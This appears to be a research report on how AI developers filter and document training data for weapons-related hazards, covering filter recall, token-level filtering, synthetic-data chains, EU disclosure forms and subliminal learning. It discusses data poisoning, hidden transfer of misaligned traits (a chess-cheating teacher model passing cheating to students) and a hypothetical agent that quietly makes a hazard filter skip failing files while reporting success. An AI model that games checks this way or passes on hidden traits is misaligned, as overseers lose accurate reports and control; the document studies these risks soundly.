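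They also examined what the filters had removed. One filter discarded every document containing any word on a blocklist of mostly sexual and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep rude words out of search suggestions. It removed about 30 million documents, totaling 42 billion tokens. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a longer document is more likely to include a listed word.

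Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

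The audit is less informative about what the blocklist missed. Dodge and colleagues note that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any listed word, but they didn't measure how much such text remained. Like the toxicity filter for Apertus, the list did not screen for weapons content, though it might have removed a medical article on sexual health.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" recommends that anyone documenting a web dataset describe its sources, its contents and what the filters excluded. Public documentation rarely covers the exclusions, and the EU doesn't ask for them on its form. If developers reported how many documents a weapons filter excluded on each topic, outsiders could judge whether it had removed dangerous protocols or mostly ordinary biology.

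### How common is this kind of documentation?

Gebru and colleagues reported in 2021 that academics had published datasheets with their datasets and that Microsoft, Google and IBM were testing them internally. Internal datasheets don't help outsiders, and there is no good count of how many exist. Model cards offer a rough comparison. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 model documentation pages on Hugging Face that found only 44.2% of models had a card.

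For the largest developers, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a better picture. Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, 20 of them about data:

| Group | Indicators | What companies need to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 12 | Main public, licensed, user, human-made and synthetic sources, crawler details, and pay and instructions for data workers |
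| Data processing | 3 | Each processing method, its purpose and how the company carries it out |
| Data properties | 5 | Size, languages, subject areas, outside access, and enough detail to replicate the data |

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators and assessed some new companies. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Seven companies submitted their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index, and the researchers compiled the other six.

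Developers that release their model weights are not reliably more open in other ways. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

None of the 20 data indicators concerns hazardous content. A company could earn the three points for data processing by explaining how it removes duplicates and badly formatted pages, if those were its only methods. If it also ran a biology filter, a full answer would have to include the filter and its purpose. On this point, the index requires more detail than the EU's public summary does.

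### The case for datasheets

Datasheets make dataset creators look at their data, or at least consider what might be in it. The question about offensive content prompted LAION to admit that its dataset contained plenty of it and to publish scores that later helped investigators, but it didn't prompt LAION to compare its images with existing lists of abuse material before release. A direct question about illegal images might have prompted that check, and one about weapons information could prompt the makers of a text dataset to search for it.

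Writing a datasheet takes time, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge, and it can go out of date when the dataset changes. The dataset's makers also can't foresee every use. These are reasons to keep the questions focused, but they don't seem to justify releasing billions of documents without describing them.

Datasheets also leave a record that others can later prove wrong, but only if the answers are specific. LAION's statement that near-duplicates exist is too vague to refute. But if a text dataset's makers wrote that they had searched every document for 200 named pathogens and techniques, had experts review the results, and removed 41,000 papers, an outsider with a copy could repeat the search and report any errors to the makers in confidence. An outsider could not check the same claim about a company's private data.

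## How reliably do automated filters remove hazardous text?

Outsiders can't search a developer's private training data, so the best evidence of how much hazardous text it still contains is usually the developer's own test of its filter. Even excellent test scores can be weak evidence about the real data, because its mix of documents is very different from the test's.

### How developers build a filter

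A filter starts with a written definition of what to remove. The people who write it must decide whether it covers all text about dangerous pathogens or only methods of making and enhancing them, and whether it includes a history of weapons programmes or a laboratory safety manual.

The developer then needs examples of both hazardous and harmless documents to train and test the filter. Hazardous documents are rare and take specialist knowledge to recognise, so developers often use substitutes. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked AI models to write some. *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter trained largely on research papers, which AI models also rewrote as lectures, articles and exams to add variety.

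Filtering usually starts with the check that needs the least computing. A simple program searches every document for a list of technical terms and approves any document that contains too few of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, about 92% of the main training documents needed no further check. This saves a lot of computing, but a hazardous document that avoids the listed terms, or uses another alphabet, enters the training data without further checks.

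A classifier then reads the documents that the keyword search flagged. It is typically a small language model fine-tuned on the labelled examples, and it gives each document a score, often between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. In *Deep Ignorance*, a threshold of about 0.01 removed 5% of documents from the later training data, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%.

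Some developers also use a larger model to recheck the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones to the training data. This can correct false alarms, but it doesn't remove hazardous documents that earlier stages failed to flag.

### Precision, recall and F1

Recall, the share of the hazardous documents that a filter catches, has a counterpart in precision, the share of the removed documents that really are hazardous. Developers often combine the two in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

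F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall matters most to someone worried about the hazardous text that remains, but it can't be worked out from an F1 score alone. A filter with an F1 of 0.94 could catch every hazardous document with a precision of 89%, or it could have perfect precision and a recall of 89%, missing about one hazardous document in nine.

F1 also depends on the share of test documents that are hazardous. Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, and it flags 950 of the hazardous ones and 50 of the harmless ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 95%. The developer then runs the filter on 100 million documents, of which one in 100,000 is hazardous. If its error rates stay the same, it again catches 950 hazardous documents and misses 50, but it also flags 5% of the harmless documents, or about 5 million. Precision falls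 to about 0.02% and F1 to about 0.04%.

*Deep Ignorance* reports results for a keyword list on two test sets. The list had a recall of 98% on both, but its precision was 58% on one and 44% on the other, which included more ordinary web documents. Both sets contained far more hazardous-style text than a web crawl would.

### Anthropic's filtering study

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers for finding material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

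| Classifier | How it judges a document | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted (two versions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, applies written rules | Very high |
| Holdout loss | Checks whether a model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | Very high |
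| FastText | A simple program weighs the words and word pairs | Very low |
| Named entities | Measures how densely listed terms occur | Lowest |

The researchers tested the classifiers on documents with known labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. A version without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. The best prompted classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. The researchers used the fine-tuned classifier on the whole training corpus because the prompted one was too expensive to run at that scale.

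They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. The researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair had the same number of training examples. A smaller training set therefore can't explain why the filtered model did worse.

At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which means the filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Performance did not drop significantly in chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy.

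The result shows that the filter removed something relevant, but no one can calculate the filter's recall from it or conclude that the filter missed two thirds of the hazardous text. A model can answer some WMDP questions from ordinary biology, and others by exploiting how the options are written. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part.

Adding the named-entity list to the fine-tuned classifier brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the results worse, even though it had scored highest in the F1 test. The resulting models did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test, and that written rules may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

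If the ranking of two classifiers can change between the test and the real corpus, their recall can presumably change too. The researchers read samples of real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these matched the material they wanted to remove. That is good evidence about the filter's precision, but to learn about its recall, they would have had to look for hazardous documents among those it had passed.

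### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A hazardous passage may be a single paragraph in a long, otherwise useful review article. A document-level filter must either keep or remove the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a filter that works on individual tokens and leaves the rest of the document in place.

Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show any skill with weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They trained a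 small classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus. During training, they either replaced medical tokens with a placeholder or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

When placeholders replaced the filtered tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Rathi and Radford also trained a mid-sized model with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed from the data. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the model's biology ability less than document filtering did.

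The token classifier was the more effective filter, but its F1 score was lower than the document classifier's (0.894 versus 0.941). One score counts tokens and the other counts documents, and a single misjudged document can contain thousands of tokens. If two developers disclosed these scores, a reader who compared them would wrongly conclude that the document classifier was the better filter.

A later comparison is less favourable to token filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters and measured loss on exam questions, which rises as the model finds the correct answers less likely. In their largest models, both kinds of filter removed 20% of tokens:

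| Increase in loss, compared with no filtering | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology questions | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token filtering suppressed medicine about 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also harmed biology about 2.3 times as much. This suggests that neither filter avoids the trade-off between suppressing medicine and preserving biology. It doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because a document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have harmed biology even more.

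Some of the other measurements in Glarou and Jaggi use held-out web documents that the filter's own classifier sorted into medical and general, so they miss any kind of medical text that the classifier misses. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their models on medical research papers and exam questions, which don't have this problem. If a developer reported only how its models do on text its own filter labelled, the results would not be an independent check of the filter.

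### Missed documents and methods that tolerate them

Filters of either kind are sensitive to labelling errors. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their token labels and found that, when a classifier was already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the material to remove and deliberately left a known share of it unlabelled, so that the filter would miss it. The model's Spanish improved quickly when even a little got through.

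A different method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text that a classifier has flagged, only the reserved part changes, and the developer deletes that part after training. In tests with Spanish as the unwanted subject, much of what the model learned from Spanish text that the classifier missed also ended up in the reserved part. In one run, the classifier missed 144 million tokens, from which the remaining network learned about as much Spanish as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6% in a separate test on Wikipedia.

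Glarou and Jaggi filter the data first, then use some of the removed documents to make the model worse at the subject. Every 50 training steps, they adjust the weights so that the model assigns a lower probability to a sample of medical text.

These methods might leave a model with less hazardous knowledge than filtering alone would. But they depend on training with the hazardous material, so a developer that used one on weapons material couldn't truthfully claim to have excluded that material from training, even if the model ended up knowing very little about weapons. A developer that only filtered could truthfully make that claim about a model that learned a good deal from documents the filter missed.

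### How much hazardous text remains?

A simple formula gives the amount of hazardous text left after filtering:

remaining tokens = corpus size × hazardous share × (1 − recall)

If a corpus has 15 trillion tokens and one in 100,000 belongs to hazardous text, it contains 150 million hazardous tokens. A filter with 95% recall would miss 5% of them, or 7.5 million, about as much text as 750 scientific papers.

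The corpus size is known, but the hazardous share is not. The table shows how much the answer depends on it:

| Hazardous share | 99% recall | 95% recall | 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 150 million | 750 million | 3 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15 million | 75 million | 300 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5 million | 7.5 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 150,000 | 750,000 | 3 million |

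A developer that knew its filter's recall was exactly 95% could still be wrong about how much hazardous text remains by a factor of a thousand. The hazardous share of the corpus also depends on how "hazardous" is defined. The same corpus could fall in the top row under a definition that covers most of virology, and in the bottom row or below it under one limited to detailed weapons protocols.

A developer can estimate how much hazardous text remains without knowing its original share of the data, by counting the tokens the filter removed and having specialists judge a random sample of them. If *H* is the number of hazardous tokens removed and *r* is the filter's recall, the number remaining is *H* × (1 − *r*)/*r*. Suppose the filter removed 3 billion tokens and specialists judge 5% of the sample hazardous, which puts *H* at 150 million. About 8 million hazardous tokens remain if recall is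 95%, 37.5 million if it is 80%, and 150 million if it is 50%.

This replaces a guess about the whole corpus with a count and an expert review, both of which a developer could carry out. But the answer now depends heavily on the filter's recall on the real data, which is the number developers know least about. *Deep Ignorance* didn't measure its filter's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

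Researchers also disagree about how much the hazardous text that filters miss matters as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective in larger models, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which someone plants malicious documents in the training data. The number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters. The analogy is imperfect because attackers design poisoned documents to influence a model, which most hazardous papers were not written to do. Still, Rathi and Radford accept that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that filters miss, and today's leading models are far larger than any in these experiments.

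### Where filters make mistakes

A single recall figure can hide large differences between kinds of data. In the earlier example of a corpus with 150 million hazardous tokens, suppose 90% of those tokens are in English prose, where the filter's recall is 95%, and the other 10% are in other languages, scans and code, where its recall is 40%. The filter then leaves 6.75 million hazardous tokens in the English prose and 9 million in the rest. The total of 15.75 million is more than double the earlier estimate, and most of it comes from a tenth of the hazardous material. A developer that tested the filter only on English prose would report 95% recall and not detect the lower recall on other data.

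Languages other than English are a weak point for filters. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained only on English, and some of its stranger false alarms came from translation exercises, including one with a sentence about drought monitoring. A classifier that wrongly flags harmless French text is probably also unreliable at detecting hazardous material in French.

Images and scanned documents pose a more basic problem, because a text filter can only judge the text that other software extracts from them. Text from old reports and poor photocopies is often garbled, so a keyword search can miss it, and a diagram may contain almost no text. This could matter for companies that scan books. Anthropic lists physical texts among the sources for Claude Opus 5.

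Code is also unlike the papers and web pages on which developers usually train these classifiers. A program can implement a scientific method without many of the words a paper would use to describe it. In *Deep Ignorance*, most of the documents removed from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, seem to have been false alarms. One was a question about protecting commercial software from reverse engineering. False alarms are not missed hazards, but they suggest that the classifier was handling text unlike its training data.

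With lawful dual-use science, it can be unclear whether a filter has made a mistake. Two virologists might disagree about whether a paper on how a virus adapts to new hosts belongs in the training data. If the developer follows one of them when labeling the test documents, the filter's recall measures agreement with that virologist. Rathi and Radford think classifiers are hard to get right for this kind of material, where a developer may care more about how the model uses the knowledge than about whether it has it.

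A filter that judges one document at a time cannot catch facts that are harmless on their own but dangerous together. Ten papers might each contain one harmless step of a dangerous process, and under most definitions the filter would be right to pass them all. Rathi and Radford give the mild example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that was trained on English web pages but picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. They also note that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. A filter could therefore have perfect recall by its own definition and still leave in text from which a model could develop a dangerous skill.

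### The cost of removing too much

A developer can always raise a filter's recall by lowering its threshold. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can suppress a subject if the developer filters aggressively and then trains a model large enough to learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. However, aggressive filtering still made their models worse in every area.

A filter that wrongly removes 1% of the harmless text from a 15-trillion-token corpus discards 150 billion tokens, roughly a thousand for every hazardous token it catches in the earlier example. These false alarms cluster around the filter's subject. The loss would hardly matter if it were spread evenly, but if biology and chemistry made up 2% of the corpus and all the false alarms fell there, the model would lose half of its training text on those subjects.

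The experiments show damage in the same subjects, though on a smaller scale. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed ordinary chemistry and biology, so they compared their filters by weighing hazard reduction against that harm. In their Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only biology articles with a broader one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The broader filter reduced the model's knowledge of biology further, but it also did more harm to its knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. Even the narrow filter made the model somewhat worse at those sciences.

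Some false positives have little to do with science. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed a news story about the Covid pandemic's effect on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Losing these documents doesn't harm a model's knowledge of biology, but when many removals are like these, a large number of removals isn't evidence that the filter works well.

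By contrast, developers of protein models can filter training data by biological category. Maiwald and colleagues compared a narrow filter, which removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, with a broader one, which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In a model with 650 million parameters, the broader filter removed 42 times as many entries and weakened predictions of viral proteins about 1.6 times as much. The model's performance on non-viral proteins barely changed.

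Removing more text doesn't have to damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects when the categories are clear and the subjects don't depend much on each other. The model does get worse at the filtered subject itself. The largest filtered model was noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, a skill that could help vaccine designers. Ordinary text is less likely to separate cleanly, because a chemistry lesson may help a model understand both medicines and poisons.

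A developer might avoid some of this drawback by offering two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users, and Shilov and colleagues could produce both from a single training run by saving a copy of the model before deleting the reserved part. Neither approach helps a developer that wants to publish the weights of a model that is good at virology.

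### Which exclusion claim can a filter support?

A developer can truthfully say it filtered its training data even if the filter worked poorly. That claim would be much more informative if the developer also published, in general terms, its definition of hazardous text, along with the kinds of data it filtered and the amount it removed.

In principle, a developer could state how much hazardous text remains after filtering, but only as a conditional estimate. Experts would need to review what the filter removed, and the developer would need to measure recall on real documents from each major kind of source. With the figures used above, it might then say that if recall is between 80% and 95%, between 8 and 38 million tokens of text meeting its definition probably remain. To measure recall, the developer would have to find rare hazardous documents among those the filter passed, which requires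 very large samples or a targeted search.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor *Deep Ignorance* reports recall on the real training corpus, so their filter tests support process claims but not quantity claims. Their experiments with trained models are evidence that filtering reduced what the models knew, but they don't measure how much hazardous text remained. An absence claim would require perfect recall on every source, and even the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in the paper's own tests.

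## What happens to disclosure when AI systems select and write the data?

A hazard filter is one of several automated steps between a web page and a trained model. AI models also choose which pages to keep, rewrite them, write new text and grade the results, and AI agents can write the code that runs these steps. The person who signs a disclosure has read almost none of the data, so what they can truthfully state depends on what the software recorded at each step and whether anyone measured its mistakes.

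### How AI models choose, rewrite and grade the data

Developers of public web datasets used to clean them mostly with simple rules, such as removing duplicates and pages with unusual statistics. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) describes how developers added model-based scoring in 2024. To build FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, researchers had a large language model grade some pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those grades to score the rest. To build DCLM-baseline, researchers ranked pages by how closely they resembled instructions and simple explanations, and kept the top 10%.

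A developer certifying a dataset filtered by a classifier can know exactly which version of the classifier was used, the cut-off and, if the software saved it, the score of every page. But the developer can't tell from these settings what the classifier let through. When Essential AI's researchers sorted FineMath 3+, a dataset of mathematical web pages, by subject, only 61.9% of its documents counted as mathematics. Physics and economics were common among the rest. The physics is harmless, but a description based on the settings would have missed it. Similarly, a classifier that rewards educational value might favour clear papers on dangerous viruses, although nobody chose to include them.

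Developers also have models rewrite web text. For the MegaMath Web Pro dataset, a classifier picked the best mathematical pages and a language model rewrote them. Arcee rephrased web text on a far larger scale for its Trinity model. With good logs, the person signing could trace each new passage to its source page, the model that rewrote it and the prompt. It is harder to know whether the passage still means the same thing, and often another model does the checking. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had one model score paraphrases for faithfulness and discarded the weaker ones. A second model rescored thousands of those that passed and rejected about 2%. At that rate, a trillion tokens of rewritten text would include about 20 billion whose faithfulness is in doubt.

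A rewriting model can also fill a gap in a garbled page with information from its training, so a hazard filter that ran only on the original pages doesn't cover the new versions.

Synthetic data has replaced or expanded much of the post-training process, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*. Models write exercises and answers, and other models grade the answers. These grades help determine what the new model learns. Software can log every prompt, answer and grade, but the grades are only as reliable as the grader. Some developers skip checking the answers, as the K2 Team did with its synthetic mathematics.

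OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a verbal tic spread through model-generated training data. OpenAI rewarded a playful style when training a personality called Nerdy. Some of the rewarded answers contained the tic, and the model began to produce it more often. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data, which reinforced the tic outside the Nerdy personality. Anyone who knew only the training settings would have expected the reward to affect Nerdy alone. OpenAI found many examples of the tic by searching GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

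Agents that build or run the pipeline are less well documented. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), an academic project with small datasets, discloses that AI tools, mainly Claude, helped write code, clean and reformat datasets, and launch and monitor experiments. Companies that sell coding agents very likely use them on their own training data too, but this is an inference, and OpenAI doesn't mention agents in its GPT-6 Astra summary.

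The person signing the disclosure could have the agent's final code and a log of its commands. Suppose an agent finds that the hazard filter crashes on damaged files, and changes the code to skip them so the job can finish. The filter's threshold is unchanged and the job reports success, but the statement "we filtered all our data" is now false. A human engineer with a deadline might do the same and leave no log. Counting the documents that enter and leave the filter would expose the problem in both cases.

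### Where these steps appear on the EU form

Most of what the person signing could know about these steps never reaches the public summary.

| Step | What the person signing can know, with good records | What the Commission asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and selecting pages | The classifier, cut-off and every score; the contents only from a sample | The general approach to selection, for large public datasets |
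| Cleaning or labelling text | The model, prompt and every change | Nothing |
| Rewriting pages | The model, prompt and source of each passage; faithfulness only from a sample | The model's name, if the provider counts rewriting as synthetic data |
| Writing exercises and answers | Every prompt and output; correctness mostly from a sample | The model's name |
| Grading answers | The criteria and every grade; the grader's accuracy only from a sample | The model's name, if the grades serve as AI feedback in training |
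| Agents writing or running code | The final code and a log of commands | Nothing |

The European Commission defines synthetic data as material for training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The definition excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, for example by adding text descriptions to images. A web page rewritten by an AI model probably counts as synthetic because it is another model's output, but a provider that regards rewriting as cleaning could in good faith leave it out of its synthetic data disclosure. For a model trained on trillions of rephrased tokens, that decision determines whether readers learn that an AI model wrote much of the data.

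A provider that downloads a public dataset written by AI lists it with its other public datasets, and in that section of the form the Commission doesn't ask which model wrote it. A filtered collection doesn't count as a new dataset on the form. A developer that used an AI model to pick out the most technical tenth of Common Crawl would still list Common Crawl, with a general note on how it chose that part. The field on illegal content doesn't cover data selection, so a developer whose AI model selected extra virology and one whose model removed it could both describe their filtering with the same vague sentence about quality.

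### The models behind GPT-6 Astra

The Commission asks providers which general-purpose models wrote their synthetic data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names three of its own models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) traces this chain of models one step further back. OpenAI doesn't name the older GPT-5.2 as a source for Astra, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives an idea of how far back such chains go.

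| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Models named as sources of synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | GPT-5, o-series models and GPT-4 family models |

OpenAI introduces each of these lists with "including", so there may be other models it doesn't name. In all three summaries it also says, in the same words, that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models". It says these help where training data is scarce for a domain, language or task, but it doesn't say which domains. Readers can't tell who made the third-party models or what they were trained on.

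OpenAI doesn't link to summaries for Astra's three sources, although its GPT-5.5 summary was already five weeks old. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) also records a July summary for one version of GPT-5.6. Models further back in the chain may have no summary at all, because older ones such as the GPT-4 family don't need one until August 2027.

An older model that writes training data for a new model can pass on what it learned. Suppose a developer removes every hazardous document from the new model's web text, then has an older model write textbook chapters on microbiology. If the older model was trained on unfiltered data, its chapters can reintroduce details the developer removed. Its training to refuse dangerous requests may not prevent this, because a request for a textbook chapter isn't dangerous.

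The developer can filter the synthetic text as well, but if it doesn't, even fairly clean synthetic text can add more hazardous tokens than the filter missed in the web text. In the earlier example, a filter with 95% recall left 7.5 million hazardous tokens in 15 trillion tokens of web text. Ten trillion synthetic tokens, about as many as K2-Horizon used, would add another 10 million if one in a million belonged to hazardous text, a tenth of the share in the unfiltered web text.

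OpenAI's disclosures about the predecessor models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, don't show how much hazardous material those models learned. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it uses safety classifiers "to help prevent or reduce" harmful or sensitive content in training, and gives sexual content involving a minor as an example. This claim describes a process and doesn't mention weapons. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI uses the same general wording about "safety filtering" as it does for Astra.

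A developer could avoid this dependence by generating data only with models it had trained on filtered data, or by filtering the synthetic text so thoroughly that the older model's knowledge no longer mattered. The second approach assumes that anything a model passes on is visible in the text it writes, and experiments on subliminal learning cast some doubt on that assumption.

### Subliminal learning

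Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. Gisler and colleagues recount that Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. The team removed any outputs that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student never received the instruction, but it chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed it on, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

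In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model. One proposed explanation is that a model's weights link unrelated tokens, so making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training a copy of the model on those numbers then makes "owl" more likely in the copy. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would not be linked to "owl" in this way. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

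Researchers have also disagreed about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on. They concluded that the effect was fragile after finding that it was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, and usually faded if the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

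Feng and colleagues trace part of this result to the experimental set-up. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each size, the smallest add-on had the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. The same data can therefore have almost no effect or a large one, depending on how the developer trains on it, so even a perfect description of the data wouldn't be enough to predict its effect.

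Gisler and colleagues ran the experiment closest to rewriting web pages. They told a small OpenAI model to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Student models trained on the paraphrases picked dolphins 19 points more often than a control group and eagles 11 points more often. The effect was only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and it was not significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the dolphin effect was still 18 points. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports similar transfer in models that read images.

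Transfer between different base models is much weaker, though Feng and colleagues found a little. In a related experiment where teachers answered ordinary questions, preferences did cross between models, but later work found subtle clues in the answers that people and AI judges could often spot.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. If that means it started from new weights, hidden signals from GPT-5.6 would probably have had little effect on it. Shared starting weights are more likely within the training of a single model, when a developer fine-tunes it on its own earlier outputs.

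### Can hidden signals carry hazardous knowledge?

These experiments didn't test hazardous subjects, and liking dolphins is very different from knowing a protocol for growing a pathogen. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether skills can pass in the same way.

Researchers invented a task that no model could have seen before: predicting how a small, random neural network turns four numbers into four others. A teacher model learned the task from 50,000 examples, after which its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the answers. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary questions, and the researchers filtered out digits and words related to the task. A student model trained on this text learned to reply with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation. Another student trained on the text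 and also saw the probabilities the teacher had given to its 32 most likely choices for each token. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula.

Ordinary text did improve a skill the student already partly had. The base model correctly counted the letters in a list of words 27.3% of the time. A student reached 59.8% after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that scored 95.2%. A student with a different base model did not improve.

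A weapons protocol consists of many specific facts, quantities and steps, and there is no evidence here that ordinary-looking text can secretly transmit one to a model that doesn't already know it. It is harder to rule out that hidden signals could strengthen partial knowledge a model kept after filtering. Still, an earlier model writing hazardous details in plain language seems a much more likely problem.

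The results for model behavior are more worrying. In another experiment, a teacher model that cheated at computer chess wrote number sequences. Students trained on these sequences, along with the teacher's probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. A filter could not reasonably flag those numbers as hazardous content, so a developer's claim to have excluded all such content would still be true.

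### Labelling all 23.6 billion documents

Automation can also give developers a far better account of their data than people could. *Essential-Web v1.0* covers 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl in 23.6 billion documents, each labelled in 12 categories. Essential AI's researchers first had a large open model label 104.6 million documents. They used some of those labels to train a model one sixty-fourth the size, which then labelled the whole collection in about a week on 512 chips. A thousand people each labelling one document a minute during working hours would need nearly 200 years to do the same.

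The labels include subject, page type, education level, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. None covers hazard, and the finest subject codes are only about as specific as "algebra", so they can't separate ordinary virology from work on making viruses more dangerous. But someone could use the labels to quickly list every advanced, technically correct document on microbiology and run a stricter filter on only those. A developer could also add a hazard label with roughly another week of computing.

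The researchers also measured recall on pages from their real corpus, the figure missing from the studies of hazard filters. People approved 42 web addresses where at least 90% of the pages were about mathematics, which yielded 16,199 documents. The large model's labels identified 98.0% of them while selecting only 0.5% of the sample. In a similar test for computer code, recall was 96.5%. The small model's recall was within 1% of the large model's.

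A developer could run the same test with a confidential list of hazardous documents. Recall would probably be lower, because a page on a mathematics site is easier to recognise than one dangerous paragraph in an ordinary review article.

The other labels have weaker support. The researchers checked them against two more AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not against people. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the large model averaged 0.74. On a random sample, it scored 0.88 for broad subject but only 0.52 for technical correctness. These scores won't reveal errors that all the models share.

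### Is automation the obstacle?

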